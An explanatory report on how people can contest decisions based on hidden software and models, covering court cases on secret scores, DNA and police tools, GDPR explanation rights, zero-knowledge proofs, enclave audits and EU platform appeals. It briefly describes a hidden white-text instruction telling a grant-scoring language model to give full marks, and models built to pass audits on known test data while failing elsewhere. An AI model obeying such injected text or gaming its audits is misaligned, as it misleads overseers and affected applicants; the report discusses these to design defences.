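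The judge was Stephen Smith, the magistrate who had complained that courts forget to unseal surveillance orders. He relied on a 1982 appeal by two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They knew the laboratory's general methods and had been able to question its director, but the appeals court thought this was no substitute for retesting the samples. Smith held that the teachers likewise needed a way to test their scores. SAS could keep its trade secrets, but the district would then have to give up the policy.

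His ruling only allowed the claim to go to trial, and the district settled in October 2017. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district agreed to stop using the system and pay $237,000 in legal fees. AFT, the national teachers' union, describes the settlement as restricting such scores and says the district also agreed to set up a panel that includes teachers to advise on appraisals.

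The teachers might have lost this case if SAS had used a zero-knowledge proof. In a footnote, Smith defined an accurate score as one that SAS's algorithm had calculated correctly, using the right data and properly tested software. SAS could have proved the calculation for every teacher without revealing its code. Teachers still could not have checked the data, because each score also depended on the results of pupils all over Texas, whose records they could not see. But a judge might have accepted the proof as the test that the teachers had lacked.

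The teachers would then have had only their claims that the scores were volatile and biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes. Smith rejected those claims, replying that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" as long as the policy is rational. The teachers' strongest legal argument was that they could not check the arithmetic, although many of them probably cared more about whether the scores measured good teaching.

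### A formula built on bad records

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. It set each person's budget with a formula, and around 2011 many budgets fell sharply. When people asked why, officials said the formula was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the federal court made the state disclose the formula.

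Experts found that the state had built the formula from its own past records after throwing out about two thirds of them because they contained errors or made no sense. In 2016 the judge ruled that the budget tool was so unreliable that it violated due process. The state later agreed in a settlement to develop a new tool.

Idaho could have produced valid zero-knowledge proofs that it had applied its formula correctly to every budget. But officials had made a mistake in building the formula, and the claimants could show this only because their experts had read it and examined the data behind it. Secrecy had hidden a separate violation in Idaho, unlike in Houston, where the secrecy itself was the violation.

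### A risk score at sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit further crimes. It rated Loomis a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. The program's maker, Northpointe, would not say how the program weighed the information it used.

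In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence imposed by a judge who had considered a risk score from a program with secret weights. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and criminal record behind the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court ruled that a score may not decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required every report containing a score to include a written warning to judges that the weights are secret and that some studies suggest the program rates too many minority offenders as high risk. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

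The Houston district had also argued that its scores were only one factor. Smith did not believe this, because the district defined an ineffective teacher by her score. He cited *Loomis* as a case in which the score had not determined the outcome. That difference is real, but it depends on whether a sentencing judge can set aside a number she has just read. The warning she receives is about scores in general, so she cannot use it to work out whether this one is wrong.

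Checking the inputs also protects a defendant less than the Wisconsin court assumed. If the form correctly lists two arrests but the program counts each of them twice, the score will be too high even though the form is accurate. A zero-knowledge proof could have ruled out that error if someone had first specified how the program should count arrests. But Loomis wanted to dispute the weights, the program's use of his sex and its reliance on statistics about other people. He would still have lost, and the state could have better answered the only objection a proof can address, that the program did not follow its specification.

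### The DNA program that dropped data

Crime scene samples often contain DNA from several people. New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to estimate whether a suspect was one of them. It reported a likelihood ratio:

*LR* = P(sample, if the suspect contributed) / P(sample, if an unknown person did instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the sample would be 1,000 times as probable if it contained the suspect's DNA as if it did not. A jury may well mistake this for the claim that he is 1,000 times as likely to be guilty as innocent.

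Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) recount in *The Right to Confront Your Accusers* that the laboratory refused for more than five years to let defence experts examine the code, even under a court order to keep it confidential. During that time, the laboratory used FST in more than 1,300 criminal cases. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered it to give the code to the defence in a gun case. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found an undisclosed function that in some circumstances dropped part of the DNA data from the calculation, including data that could have helped the defendant.

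Matthews and colleagues then ran the program on samples from the laboratory's own validation study. The function took effect in 104 of 439 samples (23.7%) and pushed the results towards including people whose DNA was not there. Nobody has rerun all the real cases, so we don't know how many defendants it harmed.

In 2017 Caproni let the public see the FST code after the news organisation ProPublica asked for it. The laboratory had already switched to another program. In 2020 New York's highest court ruled that a trial judge should not have admitted FST results without holding a hearing on whether scientists accepted the method, but it upheld the conviction because the error was harmless.

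Whether a proof that FST "ran as specified" would have exposed the function depends on who wrote the specification. If the laboratory had committed to its actual code, it could have given a valid proof in all 1,300 cases, including those where the function dropped data. If an independent scientist had written the check from the published description of the method, the proof would have failed whenever the function changed the result. If real cases had resembled the validation samples, this check would have had about a 93% chance of failing at least once in ten cases (1 − 0.763^10). The defence would have learned from a failure that something was wrong, but would still have needed the code to find out what.

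### Software the police will not discuss

American police can also withhold a method under the law enforcement privilege, on the ground that it would stop working if suspects understood it. More than 1,100 federal opinions have cited the privilege in the past 40 years, according to *Law Enforcement Privilege* (Wexler, 2025). Judges first decide whether the privilege applies and then weigh the need for secrecy against the defendant's need for the evidence. Wexler accepts that the reason for the privilege is serious but thinks judges apply it too loosely, and would have them ask how carefully the police had guarded the method before the dispute.

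In *United States v. Pirosko* (2015), police had used software to find child sexual abuse images that Joseph Pirosko was sharing online. He asked to have an expert test the software's "reliability and capabilities", partly to exclude the evidence and partly to dispute its accuracy. The federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee refused, reasoning that he had no evidence the software was faulty and that giving him access would compromise future investigations. Other courts have cited the decision more than 400 times, according to Wexler.

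Police also found images on Pirosko's laptop, so a fault in the software is unlikely to have led to a wrongful conviction. But the court's reasoning also applies when there is no other evidence. In another Ohio case, a judge refused to let the defence test a surveillance program, although its output was the only evidence for several of the charges. Defendants will seldom succeed if they must show a fault before they are allowed to look for one. The New York defendants, for example, could not have described the hidden function in FST before Adams read the code.

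A proof that the police had run a particular program would hardly have helped Pirosko. He wanted to know what the program could do, including whether it could read files that a user had never shared. Cryptographers have begun to design proofs for criminal cases. But a proof about a program's capabilities would need a precise list of what the program must not do, and the police would have to agree to test the program.

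Pirosko knew that the police had used software, but suspects whom the police found with a Stingray usually didn't know about the device. A Stingray imitates a mobile phone mast so that nearby phones reveal their identity and location. For more than a decade, police across the United States used it without telling the courts, often without a warrant. The FBI made police departments promise to withhold information about it even "in response to court ordered disclosure". Some officers misled judges about how they had found a suspect, and some prosecutors dropped charges when a judge insisted on an answer.

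Daniel Rigmaiden, a defendant who represented himself, exposed the secret after spending years in prison researching how the police had found him. In 2015 the US Departments of Justice and Homeland Security told their agents to get a warrant, with some exceptions, and by 2017 several courts had ruled that the Constitution requires one. In 2023 Homeland Security's inspector general still found that the Secret Service and the immigration enforcement agency did not always follow the rules.

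No proof would have shortened this decade of secrecy. The Stingray worked as its makers intended, and proving that would not have revealed the missing warrant to a suspect. Suspects did not know there was a device, so they would not have asked for a proof. The legal challenges that ended the practice needed very little technical detail. Once defendants knew roughly what a Stingray did, they could argue that using one was a search.

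### The European right to an explanation

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, so a company that wants to keep its algorithm secret has to justify it. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in court papers, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

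An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied, although the company had told CK nothing more. She sued again. The new court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the formula, the value the company had assigned to each fact about her, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The court then asked the EU's highest court what the law required.

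In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the European Court of Justice held that a person has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. To contest the decision, she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either. A national court might accept an explanation of how far a change in her data would have changed the result. That would be practical, but it leaves room for explanation hacking, in which the company chooses a true statement that does not reveal its mistake.

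If a company considers some of the information a trade secret, or if disclosing it would reveal other people's data, the company must give it to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The judges held that EU law does not allow this, because an authority or court must examine each case.

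The company can therefore no longer decide alone what is secret. But CK may still never see the disputed material. She would then depend on an official to test it for her, much as an Israeli detainee depends on the judge. The official is independent of the company but knows less about CK than she does.

A zero-knowledge proof could have shortened CK's case. Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a good score even though the phone company was refusing her as a bad risk, so its explanation evidently did not describe the assessment used against her. If the phone company had kept a cryptographic commitment to the score it received, Dun & Bradstreet would have had to prove that its explanation fitted that score. Otherwise, it could have given a valid proof about the good score. CK would also have needed to know which facts had lowered the score the phone company received, and Dun & Bradstreet would still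 have had to write that explanation, because a proof does not supply one.

### What national courts did next

The ruling quickly changed what German judges expected of credit agencies. Six weeks earlier, in January 2025, the regional court in Nuremberg had dismissed a man's request to know how an agency weighed his data, because the weights were trade secrets. He also had trouble showing that a score had harmed him. The LG Nürnberg-Fürth's *Reine Scorewerterstellung und -weitergabe stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung dar* (2025) records that the agency had not sent his bank a score, because he was already on a public register of debtors.

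Three months later a woman in Bayreuth won a similar claim. Every bank she had applied to for a loan of about €3,000 had refused her, mostly without giving reasons. The LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) ordered the agency to tell her what the scores it had sent out in response to 19 inquiries would have been without each item of data. It also awarded her €3,000 for distress. The judge held that trade secrecy did not prevent this disclosure. He also treated a score as a statement of fact, rejecting the older view that it is a legally protected opinion. This matters to anyone contesting a score, because a court can find a statement of fact false.

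The order is much more specific than anything the European judges required, but an agency could follow it without revealing the cause of a bad score. Suppose a woman scores 80 because she missed two phone payments, either of which is enough to put her in a riskier group. With neither on her file, she would score 93. If the agency leaves out one missed payment, the other keeps her at 80, so neither seems to matter. The judge foresaw this and told the agency to leave out similar items together. But a missed payment and a recent house move are not similar, so if those were the two items, the agency could truthfully report that leaving out either one made no difference.

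In 2018, a bank refused an applicant a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, had given the applicant a score of 85.96%, which the bank read as a risk ranging from significantly increased to high, although the file showed no missed payments. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that a court in Wiesbaden told the data protection authority in late 2025 to make SCHUFA explain this score, more than seven years after the applicant first complained. SCHUFA must rank the data by their influence and say how changes would have altered the result, but it may keep its formula and comparison groups secret.

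These orders suit zero-knowledge proofs better than anything the American courts required. An agency could commit to its formula and prove that each "score without this item" came from it, so the applicant would not have to trust the agency or wait for an official to inspect the code. But if the score simply adds up points, the formula would not stay secret for long, because each answer would reveal how many points an item was worth. A few dozen applicants who compared their answers could reconstruct much of the formula.

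Within two weeks of the European ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the financial services trade association to warn that a general description of the scoring method would probably no longer be enough. It added that companies claiming a trade secret might have to hand over the material, and that it could fine those that did not cooperate.

Austria's highest administrative court has since limited who can use the right to an explanation. In 2019, a mail-order company that sometimes automatically refused to let customers pay later asked a credit agency for a man's score. A lower court ruled that the possibility of such a refusal entitled him to an explanation. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) annulled that judgment in June 2026 because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a specific decision about him that depended on the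 score.

This follows from the wording of the law, but it creates a difficulty like the one in *Pirosko*. A shop that makes a customer pay in advance might not tell him that a score was the reason, and he may need the explanation to find out. The Bayreuth judge eased this problem by presuming, because banks pay for scores, that the score had been decisive unless the agency proved otherwise. The woman still had to show that a bank had refused her.

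Lawmakers have done less than the courts. A German bill on credit scoring lapsed when the parliament's term ended before a vote. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA had already announced in April 2025 that it would replace its old system, which could draw on more than 250 factors, with one that uses 12 published criteria and lets people calculate their own scores. The Wiesbaden judges took this into account and saw no good reason for SCHUFA to keep refusing to explain the old scores.

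## Can a challenger test evidence that stays hidden?

Joseph Pirosko asked an American court to let an expert test the software police had used to find him, and the court refused in order to protect future investigations. *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (Bitan, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to test such software while it stays hidden. The defence expert would raise challenges, and the police would have to prove their answers were true. In most privacy-preserving audits, by contrast, a challenger can only check proofs of claims the prover agreed to prove.

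### Questioning hidden police software

Bitan and colleagues started from real cases in which police had gathered evidence with a modified version of peer-to-peer software, which people use to share files directly between their computers. They propose that police add a proof mechanism to the modified software. If a case goes to court, the police can then respond fully to the expert's challenges, and she can verify the responses herself. *SoK* (Feigenbaum and Weitzner, 2025), a survey of research that combines computer science and law, connects this design with the constitutional right to "confront evidence", which lets an accused person see the evidence against him and assess its reliability.

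Suppose a police log records that a man's computer offered an illegal file at 21:14 on 3 March. His expert might ask whether every piece of the file came from his computer or some came from other people's. There is little reason to trust the answer unless the police committed to the program before the investigation and to the log as the program wrote it. Otherwise, they could write a cleaner version of the program for the trial or edit the log afterwards. Even with both commitments, the log may still have been wrong when the program wrote it.

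DEF CON's *Secret Tools* (2017), the summary of a talk at a hackers' conference, lists what a defendant would want to know about such software, including whether it works and how accurate it is. A proof about a single log can't establish either, so the expert would need results from computers whose contents she already knew.

Bitan and colleagues built a proof of concept to show that their mechanism is technically feasible, and they argue that the law could justify using it. They also consider how its existence might affect cases in which the police have not used it. A judge might ask why the police had not installed it and be slower to accept that they had to keep everything secret, which could help the defendant. But a judge who would otherwise have ordered the police to hand over the code might now accept a proof instead. The expert could then miss faults like the hidden function in New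 York's DNA software, which Nathaniel Adams might never have thought to ask about.

### Opening one person's record

The baker's first objection was that her credit file contained someone else's phone bill. To raise it, she needs to see her own record and know that it is the one the bank committed to. The bank can arrange this for all its 10,000 applicants with one short published string:

1. It commits to each applicant's record separately.
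2. It hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single string remains. It publishes that string.
3. It gives the baker her record, the random number behind her commitment, and the 14 hashes that connect her commitment to the published string.
4. Her software repeats those hashes. If it arrives at the published string, her record is in the committed set. She learns nothing about the other 9,999.

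This may not be enough, because the bank might have committed to one version of her file and scored another. The bank also has to prove that the refusal came from the record she has seen.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, suggests a similar arrangement for research funding. A public agency uses a language model to help score proposals, and keeps the model and scoring guide secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to them. For each proposal, a secure enclave signs a record containing a hash of the file the applicant submitted, a hash of the text the model read, the identity of the model and scoring guide, the time and the result. If the applicant appeals, she can check the first hash against her own file, and an independent board can check the record to see whether someone used the wrong scoring guide or changed the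 score afterwards.

The weak point is how the agency prepares the text. An applicant might hide an instruction in white letters telling the model to give full marks, so the agency's software first removes everything except the readable text and the section headings. It could also remove a chart pasted in as a picture. The two hashes will differ whenever the software removes anything, so she cannot learn from them whether it removed something important. She needs to see the cleaned text, which the agency could show her without revealing much, since she wrote it. Bicakci does not claim that the signed record proves the evaluation was fair or scientifically correct.

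Some records also contain other people's private information. The file on the suspended toxicology student might name a user who reported her. Starling Lab's *Document Redaction* describes a zero-knowledge proof that a published PDF differs from the original only by added black boxes. The student could be sure that nobody had rewritten the remaining text, but she could not tell whether a black box covered the other user's name or a sentence that cleared her.

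### Reading a random sample

The baker's own record cannot show how often the bank makes mistakes. A trusted reader, such as a regulator's inspector, could estimate that by opening a random sample of the hidden records. If 2% of the records are wrong and she opens 150, the chance that she finds no errors is 0.98^150, or about 5%. The bank has to commit to the records before the sample is drawn, and someone other than the bank has to choose which ones she opens, perhaps using numbers from a later public lottery.

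The calculation assumes she recognises every error she sees. If she notices only half of them, her chance of finding nothing rises to 0.99^150, or about 22%, and she would have to open about 300 records to bring it back to 5%. She may do much worse with errors like the baker's, because another customer's phone bill looks exactly like a real debt. The bank could instead send each of the 150 records to the customer it describes and ask whether it is correct. Some customers won't reply, and others may deny debts they owe, but customers are far more likely than an inspector to notice a bill that isn't theirs.

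### Letting the challenger choose the check

Bamberger and colleagues describe how a prosecutor could use secret forensic software in court. A regulator approves the program and signs it digitally. The prosecutor then proves in zero knowledge that a program with a valid signature gave the reported result when run on the evidence in this case. The court and the defendant check the proof.

The regulator must decide how precisely to describe the program it approves. If it signs one exact file, the prosecution needs a new approval for every new type of computer. If it signs a more general description, the laboratory can make more changes without new approval. In New York, employees of the medical examiner's office apparently decided for themselves which changes to the DNA software needed new approval. Requiring the regulator's signature would return that decision to the regulator, but the defendant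 would still have no influence over what the prosecutor proves.

A challenger who can choose the check could show, without reading any code, that the bank misapplied its rule. The bank's policy disregards missed payments more than two years old, and the baker suspects that the software counted hers. She asks the bank to prove what chance of repayment the committed program gives her file with and without the old missed payment. If the program follows the policy, the two answers will be the same. If they are 87% and 91%, the software broke the policy.

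Her check tests the program on two inputs, but Pirosko wanted to know what the police software was capable of, which no number of individual runs can settle. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove that secret software satisfies a public specification of how it must behave over time. For example, a specification might require the program to eventually log every file it downloads. The proofs use ranking functions, which give each state of the program a number. If the number falls at every step and cannot fall below zero, the program must eventually reach the required state. The owner proves in zero knowledge that the hidden program has such a function.

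Pirosko's expert might write a different specification, requiring that the program never open a file outside the folder the user has shared. She would have to write it in formal terms, and a careless definition could let the program meet the specification but still expose what was in a private file by reading a preview image that the computer had stored elsewhere. The police would also have to prove that the program they checked was the one they ran.

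### Disputing a calculation

Some recent designs assume that a result is correct unless someone disputes it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* includes a procedure for two parties who disagree about a model's output. Each party commits to every intermediate result of its own calculation. A referee compares the two calculations at the halfway point. If they match there, the disagreement starts in the second half; otherwise, it starts in the first. The referee keeps halving the remaining section until she finds the first step where they differ, then recalculates only that step. This takes about 30 rounds for a calculation with a billion steps. If at least one party is honest, the referee always accepts the correct claim.

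This requires little work from the referee, and the parties reveal only the inputs and weights for a single step. But the challenger must be able to run the model to take part. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025), a design for AI services on blockchains, likewise expects a challenger to recompute the answer before disputing it. The baker cannot do this, although a regulator or a rival laboratory with a copy of the model could do it for her.

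*EigenAI* (2026) comes closer to what she needs, because a person who can't run the model herself can still have it rerun. For a fixed period after the service publishes a result, anyone can request a lightweight check by a few randomly chosen computers or lodge a formal challenge. In a challenge, a larger committee reruns the calculation in secure enclaves and votes on whether the answer is identical. An operator whose answer was wrong can lose a deposit.

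A rerun can show that the operator used a different program or altered the output, but it cannot expose a fault in the program itself. If the bank's software wrongly counts old missed payments, every committee member who reruns it will get the same refusal.

### Running the challenger's own test

Outsiders who doubt an AI system deserved to pass its audit often object that the auditor examined the wrong evidence. Suppose a medical chatbot passed a test of general medical knowledge, but a group of nurses thinks it gives dangerous advice about children's doses. The nurses could write 500 questions of their own and run them in a secure enclave, taking the auditor's role in the design of Schnabl and colleagues. They would look up the audited model's hash in the public log, then send the enclave their encrypted questions and the program that marks the answers. The enclave would confirm that the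 developer had loaded the model with that hash before running the test.

For a small model, the test would take about 15 hours and cost about $6 at the prototype's speed and price, assuming each question and answer together take 200 tokens.

The developer reasonably worries that the marking program, which runs close to the secret model, could leak parts of it in the results. Schnabl and colleagues therefore isolate the program and release only a single overall score. But then the nurses learn that the chatbot failed 60 questions but not which ones, so they cannot show anyone the dangerous advice. In the original design, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand. A regulator could also read the nurses' program and, if it is harmless, let the enclave release the failed answers.

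The developer might also object that the enclave tested a worse model than the one on sale. The prototype had to use a compressed model, which answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on a standard multiple-choice test. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% on an ordinary graphics processor. The enclave can prove that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but not that they give the same advice about doses. An enclave with a suitable graphics processor would remove this objection for models small enough to fit on the processor.

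Criminal defendants could use the same arrangement. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) proposes adversarial testing so that defence lawyers can look for weaknesses in the software behind forensic evidence. Software vendors have used contracts to bar independent audits and trade secret law to block demands for their code. An enclave weakens the trade secret argument, because the defence receives only test results. But the defence also needs data to test the software on, and American defence lawyers often cannot search national DNA databases for evidence of innocence, though police can search them for evidence of guilt.

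### Drawing fresh data after the commitment

A developer that knows the audit data in advance can build a model that passes on those data and fails elsewhere. Luck and colleagues show that the auditor can prevent this by drawing the test cases only after the developer has committed to its model and training data. The developer then proves how the committed model performs on those cases. This answers the objection that the auditor examined the wrong evidence, at least when the concern is that the developer prepared for the test.

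Suppose the auditor tests a model on 1,000 fresh cases. By a standard statistical bound, the chance that the model scores at least 5 percentage points above its true accuracy is at most e^(−2 × 1,000 × 0.05²), or about 0.7%. The bound holds no matter how the developer trained the model, but only if the cases are independent of the model and its training data.

Luck and colleagues looked for this weakness in nine published audit schemes. Three were vulnerable, and three more would be if the auditor used public test data, as their descriptions suggest. Of the three that resisted the attack, two require auditing to continue while the developer's customers use the model.

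Fresh data are expensive because the auditor can seldom use them twice. Once the developer has seen the cases, it can train the next version on them. For a model that reads medical scans, each audit might require doctors to diagnose 1,000 new patients. The developer could also keep submitting bad models until one passes by luck. If each bad model has a 1% chance of passing, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 will pass. The auditor should therefore publish the failed attempts too.

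The result also applies only to cases like those in the sample. If all the scans came from a large city hospital, a rural clinic with older scanners has good reason to doubt that the certificate applies to its patients. The clinic could test this by supplying its own scans as the fresh data.

### Rationing the answers

Every answer about hidden evidence reveals something, even if the proof that the answer is correct reveals nothing more. A yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, so a challenger can identify one secret among 2^*q* possibilities with *q* well-chosen questions.

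| Secret | Possibilities | Yes-or-no answers needed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 60 people informed the police | 60 | 6 |
| The date of a meeting in a given year | 365 | 9 |
| A secret income limit between €1 and €100,000 | 100,000 | 17 |
| Every parameter of an 8-billion-parameter model, stored in 4 bits each | 2^(32 billion) | 32 billion |

Someone has to limit the number of questions, and the right limit depends on the secret. The nurses can safely receive 500 answers from a large language model, since these would reveal only a tiny part of it. If a special advocate could ask nine questions on behalf of the man accused of meeting an extremist in a café, the answers might reveal the date. The last row overstates how well a large model is protected, because a competitor can train a useful imitation on the answers without recovering every parameter.

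A limit on each person's questions doesn't work if people share what they learn. A thousand customers with five questions each can ask 5,000 between them, and some may be competitors posing as customers. A referee could instead set one limit for the whole secret, but the first few challengers might use it up. Publishing every answer would help keep challengers from using up the limit on questions the bank has already answered. The referee could also give priority to questions that matter to many people, such as whether the software counts old missed payments.

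### Not knowing what to ask

The baker knew which rule to test because her bank had published its policy and she knew her own payment history. Many challengers know much less, and as Wexler writes in *Law Enforcement Privilege*, "You can't question a secret you haven't been told."

*(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of American public defenders, found that some did not know software had produced the evidence against their clients. Sometimes the government chose not to disclose the use of software, and in other cases the only clue was the wording of a laboratory report. A traditional DNA report might say that 1 person in 5 billion has a certain profile. A report from newer software might say that the evidence is 5 billion times more likely if the defendant contributed to the sample. A lawyer who does not recognise the difference has no reason to ask about the software.

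Even lawyers who know about the software may need several attempts to request the right evidence. Training material from NACDL, an association of American criminal defence lawyers, describes a peer-to-peer case that took a number of requests "to peel back each layer", with each new document suggesting what to ask for next. According to the material, only an expert can make the right requests. This conflicts with rationing questions, because the challengers who know least need to ask the most, and a referee may mistake their early attempts for a fishing expedition.

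Standard questions could help. An expert who didn't suspect a hidden function could still have asked New York's laboratory whether the result changed when each piece of DNA data was removed in turn. If removing one piece made no difference, the program was probably ignoring it. A challenger can also use random samples without a theory about what went wrong. But standard questions will mostly find the kinds of faults that experts have seen before, and someone must first tell the defendant that there is a program to question.

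### Refusal and payment

Like the audits, these tools depend on the prover's cooperation, some of it long before any dispute. If the police did not commit to the program and log at the time, a defendant cannot make them do so later.

Better design can make some refusals harder. To obtain its certificate, a developer might have to leave an encrypted copy of its model with the regulator and arrange for approved enclaves to receive the key. The nurses could then run their test without asking the developer again. But the copy would attract thieves, and a flaw in an enclave could expose the model, so developers would have a serious reason to object.

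The cost of the proofs is a weaker objection. Scaramuzza and colleagues find that full zero-knowledge audits suit cases where someone requests a proof, while sampling suits systems that produce a constant stream of results. A dispute is a request for proof, so if a bank makes 10,000 decisions and 200 applicants object, the bank needs to prove only 200 results. It still has to commit to all the records, but that takes little computation. Bamberger and colleagues consider it natural for the party with the secret to produce the proof, since nobody else can. The baker may still need to pay an expert to write her question and interpret the answer, which could easily cost more than the proof.

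*A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) proposes paying challengers for the flaws they find. If a developer claimed that its model rejects prohibited requests, for example, anyone who showed otherwise would earn money. This could attract skilled people to look for faults in widely used models. But the protocol works only where mistakes are later discovered, and a bank that refuses the baker never finds out whether she would have repaid. Challengers would also earn little from correcting one refused loan.

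Some of the blockchain designs require payment from the challenger instead. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* requires a deposit with each dispute. The deposit discourages frivolous challenges, but it would also discourage the baker, who applied for a loan because she had no money to spare.

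## What procedures could give back the power to object?

The baker cannot afford a deposit, but the law could make her bank pay for the appeal. The law could also decide who loses if the bank refuses to answer, which no proof system can do.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that Americans should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, and they sort the possible designs by two choices. Lawmakers can write a detailed rule, which fixes the notice a person must receive, the form of her complaint and the deadline for an answer. Or they can write an open standard, which says that she may contest the decision and leaves the details to whoever applies it. They must also choose whether to give her only a procedure or to name grounds on which she can win. For the baker, the four combinations might look like this:

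| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule | The bank must give written reasons within 7 days and answer an appeal within 30 | The same, and the bank must reverse a refusal that rests on another customer's debt |
| Open standard | A customer may contest a refusal | A customer may contest an inaccurate or unfair refusal |

The GDPR gives people a right to contest automated decisions but leaves the procedure open. According to Lyons and colleagues, guidance suggests that the company must review its own decision but does not specify how. A bank that keeps its evidence secret may therefore decide that a review means running the same software again. A procedure that doesn't state the grounds for overturning a decision has a different fault, since the bank can comply by sending a refusal within a thirty-day deadline.

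Hidden evidence is therefore a good reason to write the procedure in detail, especially the deadlines and the duties to disclose, because the party with the secret gains by stalling. The grounds for objecting are better left broad, because nobody drafting a law would have thought to list a hidden function that drops DNA data.

### Appeals against social media platforms

EU lawmakers chose a detailed procedure for disputes with online platforms, and enough people now use it to show how appeals work when one side holds the evidence. Lyons and colleagues describe an earlier survey by Myers West of 519 social media users. Some platforms offered no review, and many of the 230 people who had appealed had difficulty, often because they received no instructions or no reply.

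Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or restricts an account must explain why, in what the European Commission calls "clear and specific statements of reasons". Article 20 lets the user complain to the platform, and Article 21 lets her go to an independent body outside the courts. People can also use these procedures when a platform leaves up a post they reported. The platform must engage with the independent body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision. There are now eleven of these bodies (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, 2026). All are free to users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses.

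Platforms handle most disputes themselves. Over two years, users appealed internally against 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

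Their work has grown quickly since. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). Its own *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, gives the most detailed figures.

| What the user disputed | Disputes within the Centre's scope | Decided without the platform's evidence | Overturned when the Centre saw the content |
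|---|---|---|---|
| A post the platform left up | Nearly 5,000 | About a third | 63% |
| A post the platform removed | About 2,000 | About two thirds | 52% |
| A suspended account | More than 5,000 | Nearly all | 35% |

The Centre asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. It did so in 7,378 cases, 72% of its decisions.

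The table suggests that default decisions become more common as the platform controls more of the evidence. When a user complains about a hateful post that is still online, the Centre may simply follow the link the user supplied. A suspended user may not know which post led to the suspension. The procedure can work well when the platform sends the evidence. For example, TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech and later sent the Centre the post. The Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok reported that it had carried out the decision.

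The Berlin body User Rights has the same difficulty. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that it decided 66% of its cases about restricted content on the basis that information was missing, almost always in the user's favor. They also report that TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in close to 90% of disputes, and Meta in about 13%. Some of them work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in more cooperation. But that interest doesn't easily explain why two platforms facing the same body differ so much.

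Users also have limited grounds for appeal. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether the platform followed its own policies, so a user whose post clearly broke a bad policy will usually lose. Sullivan and colleagues also think the fee structure increases the number of disputes, although lawmakers meant it to improve quality.

On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of Meta's promises legally binding. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), Meta has four months to put its tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, where users had needed 11 to 20. Easier forms will bring more disputes, but they do little for a suspended user while platforms withhold the evidence.

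### A gist and a technical advocate

The duty to give reasons resembles European courts' requirement that people in national security cases be given the gist of the case against them. From the gist of an AI verdict, the toxicology student might learn that the company suspended her for 12 questions about poisons sent from her account on the evening of 4 May. She could then produce her exam timetable, or show that somebody else was using her account.

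A gist of a model's decision is harder to write than a gist of an informant's report. An official can summarize the report by shortening the accusation in it. A credit score contains no accusation, so the bank has to construct a reason, and it may choose one that is true but hides its mistake. A gist of a safety test can instead reveal too much, because a precise description of the wrong answers would give away the questions.

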